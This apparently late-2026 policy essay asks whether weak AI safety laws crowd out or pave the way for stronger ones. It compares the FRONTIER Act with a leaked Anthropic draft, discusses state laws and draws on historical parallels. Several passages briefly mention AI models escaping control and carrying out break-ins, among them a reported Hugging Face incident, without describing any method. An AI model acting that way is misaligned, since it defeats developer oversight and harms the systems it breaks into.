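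The GDPR provides some evidence of how companies that deploy software respond to regulation, though not about AI. Websites at first reacted cautiously, using fewer outside vendors and favouring the largest ones. Hospitals and banks may respond to AI law in a similar way by choosing the biggest supplier with the right documents. They might then check the product less carefully, or they might end up with a better one, and counting vendors can't show which.

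The American public doesn't seem to feel safe. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, nearly nine months after SB 53 took effect, most respondents were worried about AI companies. But the poll followed several widely reported break-ins by AI models, and it can't show what people would have said without the law. People can also worry about the industry and still trust the chatbot on their phone.

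The CE mark that hiring software will have to carry could allow a more direct test of whether regulation reassures users and buyers. Researchers could give recruiters the same program with and without the mark and plant some bad recommendations in its output. If recruiters caught fewer of them when the mark was there, that would be a reassurance effect in the setting the law covers.

### When more use does no harm

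Even if such a test showed that the mark made people use AI more, the extra use might be good for them. Suppose that doctors misread 100 of every 1,000 scans, a good AI tool misreads 60, and a bad one misreads 140. If a safety mark persuades a hospital to switch 1,000 scans to AI, patients suffer 40 fewer errors with the good tool and 40 more with the bad one. AI use rises by the same amount in both cases, so measuring use alone would not show whether the mark helped or harmed patients.

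The mark helps patients as long as more than half the tools that carry it are good. If nine in ten are good, hospitals prevent an average of 32 errors for every 1,000 scans they switch to marked tools. If only three in ten are good, the switch causes an average of 16 extra errors per 1,000 scans. The threshold of one half would change if the gap in accuracy between the tools and the doctors were different.

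Too little trust also does harm. In the first experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues, the students who held back faced the smaller risk. A hospital that refuses a good tool because it doubts every AI company makes a similar mistake, and a law that let it identify the good tools would reduce harm by increasing use. Even the extra risk-taking that Peltzman described benefited the drivers, who arrived sooner, but not the pedestrians they endangered.

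Evaluations should measure whether a law makes people trust safe systems more than unsafe ones. Buyers can get a rough idea by asking how often products fail to earn a certification mark or lose it. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked two privacy seals in its first ten years.

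## Do weak laws block stronger ones or lead to them?

A weak law can reassure voters, legislators and users. If they believe the law has dealt with a danger, they may stop asking for a stronger one, an effect called crowding out. But a weak law can also provide officials, records and legal terms that make the next law easier to write. There are historical examples of both, and several AI laws and bills are now far enough along to compare with them.

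### Experiments on crowding out

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can prevent strict rules by volunteering for mild ones. They ran experiments with three groups that press for environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. They told some participants that companies had joined a voluntary environmental programme, then compared how much government regulation participants wanted. Even modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

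By that measure, the White House accord of September 2026 should do less to crowd out stronger laws than it would have if Microsoft and Amazon had signed it. The effect on officials is more worrying than the effect on voters, because officials draft the rules and might be expected to see how little a programme does.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, studied whether a weak government measure, rather than a corporate one, reduces support for a stronger one. The weak measure was a nudge that enrolled households in a green energy plan unless they opted out, and the strong one was a carbon tax, which would cut emissions far more but cost people money. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, participants supported the tax less when the nudge was also offered. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of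 solving the problem cheaply.

When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax, and support for the nudge itself didn't fall. So a politician who backs a weak AI law may do less damage by describing it honestly, as Newsom did when he said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

Both studies measured opinions minutes after people had read about a policy, and both concerned the environment. Legislators take years over a law, and lobbyists, elections and accidents affect the outcome. The German summer smog law is better evidence that crowding out happens outside surveys, because press interest collapsed after the law passed, but it is a single case. Still, the experiments make it hard to dismiss crowding out as just an excuse for opposing modest bills.

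### How a weak law can forbid a stronger one

Weak laws can erode support for stronger ones to varying degrees, but they can block them more directly through preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules on a subject. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. States can go further than a federal rule that sets only a minimum, but if Congress also sets a maximum, no state can exceed it until Congress changes the law.

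A weak law can delay stronger rules without preventing them, as cigarette warnings in the United States show. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission planned to require a warning, on packets and in advertisements, that smoking could cause death from cancer. The next year Congress passed a law requiring packets to say only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The same law stopped the commission and the states from requiring any health warning in advertisements, but that restriction was temporary and expired in 1969. The commission then threatened to act again, and Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. Without the expiry date, the tobacco companies would have had much less reason to accept stronger rules.

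In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Salib had pointed out that no state then had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so the ban would have left the country with no such law at any level of government. One state law could not create a patchwork of state rules, and Congress could still override badly written laws if they later multiplied.

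Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different bargain in June 2026. Their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act offered federal safety rules in exchange for limits on the states. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, thought its safety rules were the best proposed at the federal level. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that it preempted state law so broadly that the bill would do net harm unless Congress changed it.

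### Two federal proposals

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its ban on state rules covers only three subjects but has no end date. In October, Politico published a rival text that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices in confidence.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^25 training operations |
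| Outside evaluators | The Commerce Department licenses them and can revoke the licence | They register with the department but certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The department issues an order, and courts review it afterwards | The department must first persuade a federal court |
| Later rules | The department sets minimum standards and reviews them every year | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
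| State laws displaced | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | The same subjects, plus state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act borrows much of SB 53, including safety frameworks and most of its definition of catastrophic risk, but goes further. Loss of control of a model would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours. Every developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a yearly outside audit of whether it followed its framework.

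The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge both whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. It would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to note any limits on its access. The department could order a new assessment to check the findings, much as researchers in Gujarat repeated some of the pollution auditors' measurements.

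The company would still choose its evaluator, however, and the evaluator would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so its main reason to be strict would be the threat of losing its licence. The standard is also loose, since a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a company could put a very large number on the benefits. The bill's fines are for failing to hire an evaluator, give it access or file reports, not for leaving a risk too high. The department would have to write rules on when a company must correct a problem, and the strength of the system would depend on them.

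Anthropic's draft is broader in one respect, because its computing threshold is ten times lower, with a revenue test of $500 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

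### Who has to go first

The two texts differ most in what happens to a model during a dispute over it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. In an emergency, the secretary could skip the usual warning.

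The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 more to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the department would have five days left to issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not intervene until the final order. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately ignored one could face ten years in prison.

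Anthropic's draft would reverse the sequence by requiring the department to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk, on the scale SB 53 defines, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim reports that the court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The draft would also limit what state courts and legislatures could do, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

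The critics' objection to the evaluators resembles the lesson of TRUSTe's privacy seals. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Politico, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But an evaluator paid in full for one contract could still lose the next. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bullock's prediction that, without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The FRONTIER Act has a similar payment rule for its yearly audits, so the two texts differ here on licensing, which covers only the evaluators of the largest companies.

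Hashim's most serious complaint is that the draft is rigid. It would override the state laws and give no federal agency the power to tighten the rules, so only Congress could improve them. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, argued that a federal law that overrides state safety laws should at least create a system "that can evolve in time".

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legal language, and that the company had shared it with a few offices that asked what the proposals would look like as a bill. The draft did not include everything the company wanted.

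Cimino said that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, but that some members had deep reservations about passing a bill that didn't constrain state or federal regulation. Anthropic would change the wording so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. On blocking, the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, with safeguards against abuse of a considerable power. The thresholds for harm came from California law, and Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

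The fear of abuse is reasonable. A secretary of commerce who could shut down a company's main product for 45 days, leaving it almost no recourse to a court, could use the threat to extract favours or punish a critic. Hashim and Mowshowitz connect the draft with Anthropic's fear of how the government might treat the company. Mowshowitz accepts that the danger is real but rejects Cimino's comparison with workplace safety, where a court can issue a temporary order without hearing the employer first. Mistakes with frontier AI may also be impossible to undo.

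The two concerns are easier to reconcile than the texts suggest. Congress could let the department suspend a model at once but require a judge to review the order within a few days. This would keep a dangerous model from running before the review, and a wrongly suspended company would lose only a week of sales.

Anthropic's reply is weakest when judged by its own earlier standard. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company said state laws should stay in place unless Congress matched or exceeded the rigour of Anthropic's proposals. A draft without licensed evaluators or any power to update the rules does not obviously meet that test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that on 7 December the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task.

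### The case for one national rule

Developers release the same model in every state, so fifty sets of rules could mean fifty versions of the same paperwork. In a statement that Rep. Jay Obernolte's office published, Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, argues for uniform standards instead of a patchwork. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state emergency office lacks. Some scholars whom Salib answers favour rules on catastrophic risk but worry that one state's attitude to risk would end up governing the whole country.

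So far, state laws differ little. AEI describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can mostly comply with all three laws by meeting the strictest deadline and the fullest list of required contents. The argument for a single rule would be stronger if states began to require incompatible tests. Until then, a common reporting form would remove most of the duplication without stopping any state from requiring more.

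The FRONTIER Act would still be a good trade in some ways, because no state has licensed evaluators or the power to suspend models. Its weak point is that the preemption clause has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably apply at once. Developers, however, would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the department would have six months to set up its incident reporting system. California might therefore lose the ability to enforce SB 53 before the federal duties replacing it took effect. A lawyer could argue that the clause spares existing laws because it bars only "new substantive obligations", but Hashim reads the bill as displacing all three states' laws.

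Congress could avoid the gap by suspending each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect. It could also make preemption lapse if the department missed its deadlines. That would give companies a reason they otherwise lack to want the rules finished.

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed the bill, H.R. 9925, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's text has no sponsor, and its promised revision is still pending. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report that Newsquawk (2026) relayed.

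### When the weak law came first

The best-known example of a weak agreement leading to a stronger one is the Vienna Convention, signed in March 1985. By the early 1980s scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments could not agree on how to restrict CFCs, so the convention set no limits. It committed them to do research, share information and cooperate. They also agreed to keep negotiating, aiming to sign binding limits in 1987.

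Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also required regular scientific reviews and let the parties tighten existing limits by vote, without every country ratifying a new treaty. By 1992 they had moved the rich countries' complete phase-out forward to 1996. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

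The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole was the most visible turning point, though scientists had not yet settled its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had also dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. American companies faced possible domestic rules that would not bind their foreign competitors, and they had some hope of selling the replacements. AI also has few producers, but a company that holds back a dangerous model has no substitute of equal value to sell.

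Supporters of the US Civil Rights Act of 1957 weakened it to get it past southern senators. They removed a section that would have let the attorney general sue over segregated schools and other civil rights violations. The final law dealt mostly with voting. It created a Commission on Civil Rights to investigate and report, gave the Justice Department a Civil Rights Division, and let the attorney general seek court orders against people who obstructed voters. These case-by-case lawsuits achieved little, and in Mississippi fewer than 7 percent of eligible Black citizens had registered to vote by 1964.

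The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned segregation in restaurants and hotels, discrimination in employment, and discrimination in programmes that received federal money. The 1957 act had helped by producing evidence and experienced lawyers, but street protests did more. Television viewers had watched the police in Birmingham, Alabama, turn dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators in 1963, and President Johnson pressed for the bill after Kennedy's murder. Nobody can say whether Congress would have passed the 1964 act without the earlier one, but writing it would probably have taken longer.

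These two stories are popular because they ended in strong laws. Most strong laws follow a weaker one, since legislators seldom begin with the strictest version. But that doesn't show that weak laws lead to strong ones. Suppose that 100 problems get a weak law first and 10 of them later get a strong one, while 20 problems get no weak law and 4 of them get a strong one. The problems with no weak law were twice as likely to get a strong one. Someone who looked only at the strong laws could wrongly conclude that weak laws help, because 10 of the 14 had a weak predecessor.

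The Vienna model, with a general commitment first and binding limits later, failed on climate change. The 1992 climate convention followed it, and binding limits came in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. The convention had regular meetings, scientific reviews and a permanent staff, but these were not enough when real limits cost much more than they had for ozone and affected so many industries.

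### Are the AI laws getting stronger?

New York's experience fits both theories. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, resembled the vetoed SB 1047. It required the largest developers to prevent "unreasonable" risks of disaster and carried penalties of $10 million to $30 million, by Salib's account. California enacted SB 53 in September. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December on the understanding that legislators would replace much of it with text close to California's. They dropped the general duty to prevent unreasonable risk and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

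California's weaker law, SB 53, had thus given New York Governor Kathy Hochul a reason to ask for less. But the New York law, which applies from January 2027, also improves on California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Without SB 53, Hochul might still have weakened the bill, or vetoed it as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. If she would have vetoed it, SB 53 saved the New York law.

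Illinois is better evidence that weak laws lead to stronger ones. Its law, SB 315, added the yearly independent audits that California had dropped. The legislature passed it before the Hugging Face incident became public, so the incident doesn't explain the addition. The FRONTIER Act then combined the audits with licensing and emergency powers. Over two years, a strong American bill failed, a weak law passed, and later measures regained some of the first bill's strength.

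But only the weaker versions are in force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protection among the requirements of the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, but the July bill has no such section. A proposal can lose parts at every stage, which is a reason to count only what a legislature has enacted and a regulator can use.

### Laws weakened before they begin

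In May 2024, Colorado passed a stronger kind of AI law than California's, though on a different subject. It required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to assess their systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law due to apply from January 2027.

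The replacement law drops the general duty of care. It mainly gives people the right to know when software has influenced a decision, to get an explanation of a bad outcome and to ask for a human review. Those rights may be useful, and they are easier to enforce than "reasonable care". But the state received credit in 2024 for a law that has never applied to anyone.

A long gap between signing and starting gives opponents a second chance to change a law when fewer people are watching. The EU postponed its high-risk rules in a similar way, though the duties survived. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, which was possible partly because it required little that companies weren't already doing. A legislature with a more demanding law could start the simple duties, such as reporting incidents, straight away. Legislators who wanted to repeal the law would then have to remove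 duties that companies had begun to meet.

### What makes the stronger law more likely

There are too few cases to measure how much each feature of a weak law matters. Preemption has the clearest effect, because it removes the places where a stronger law might pass first. New York and Illinois could improve on SB 53 only because no federal law forbade it. An expiry date limits the damage by making companies negotiate again, as it did with cigarette advertising.

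Rule-making power can partly replace that competition between states, because officials can tighten a standard in months, whereas Congress may need years. But officials must also be willing to act, and the EPA spent two decades avoiding the strict standards that section 112 of the Clean Air Act required it to write. If the Commerce Department were unwilling to act under the FRONTIER Act, no state could step in on those three subjects. Combining broad rule-making powers with permanent preemption is therefore risky.

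Review clauses help less than their supporters hope, since a review can loosen a law as easily as tighten it. Colorado's legislators reviewed their law and removed its main duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, the review of coverage thresholds every two years could only narrow the law. The Montreal Protocol's reviews worked because scientists supplied new evidence and the parties could act on it by vote.

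Permanent staff probably do more than a review date to help a weak law lead to a stronger one. The Civil Rights Division's lawyers learned where the 1957 act failed through years of winning and losing cases. New York's new office could likewise find the gaps in the state's AI law if the state funds it well, while California has no comparable agency to notice what SB 53 misses.

Visible disasters have done the most to speed up strong laws, but waiting for one is a poor plan when the first may kill thousands of people. The Antarctic ozone hole was more useful than a disaster because it alarmed governments before most of the harm had occurred. Reports of escaped models and failed safeguards could give a similar warning if legislators and the public saw them, but California will publish only combined, anonymised figures once a year. A state that wanted its weak law to lead to a stronger one could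 publish a short account of each incident within weeks, leaving out whatever would help an attacker.
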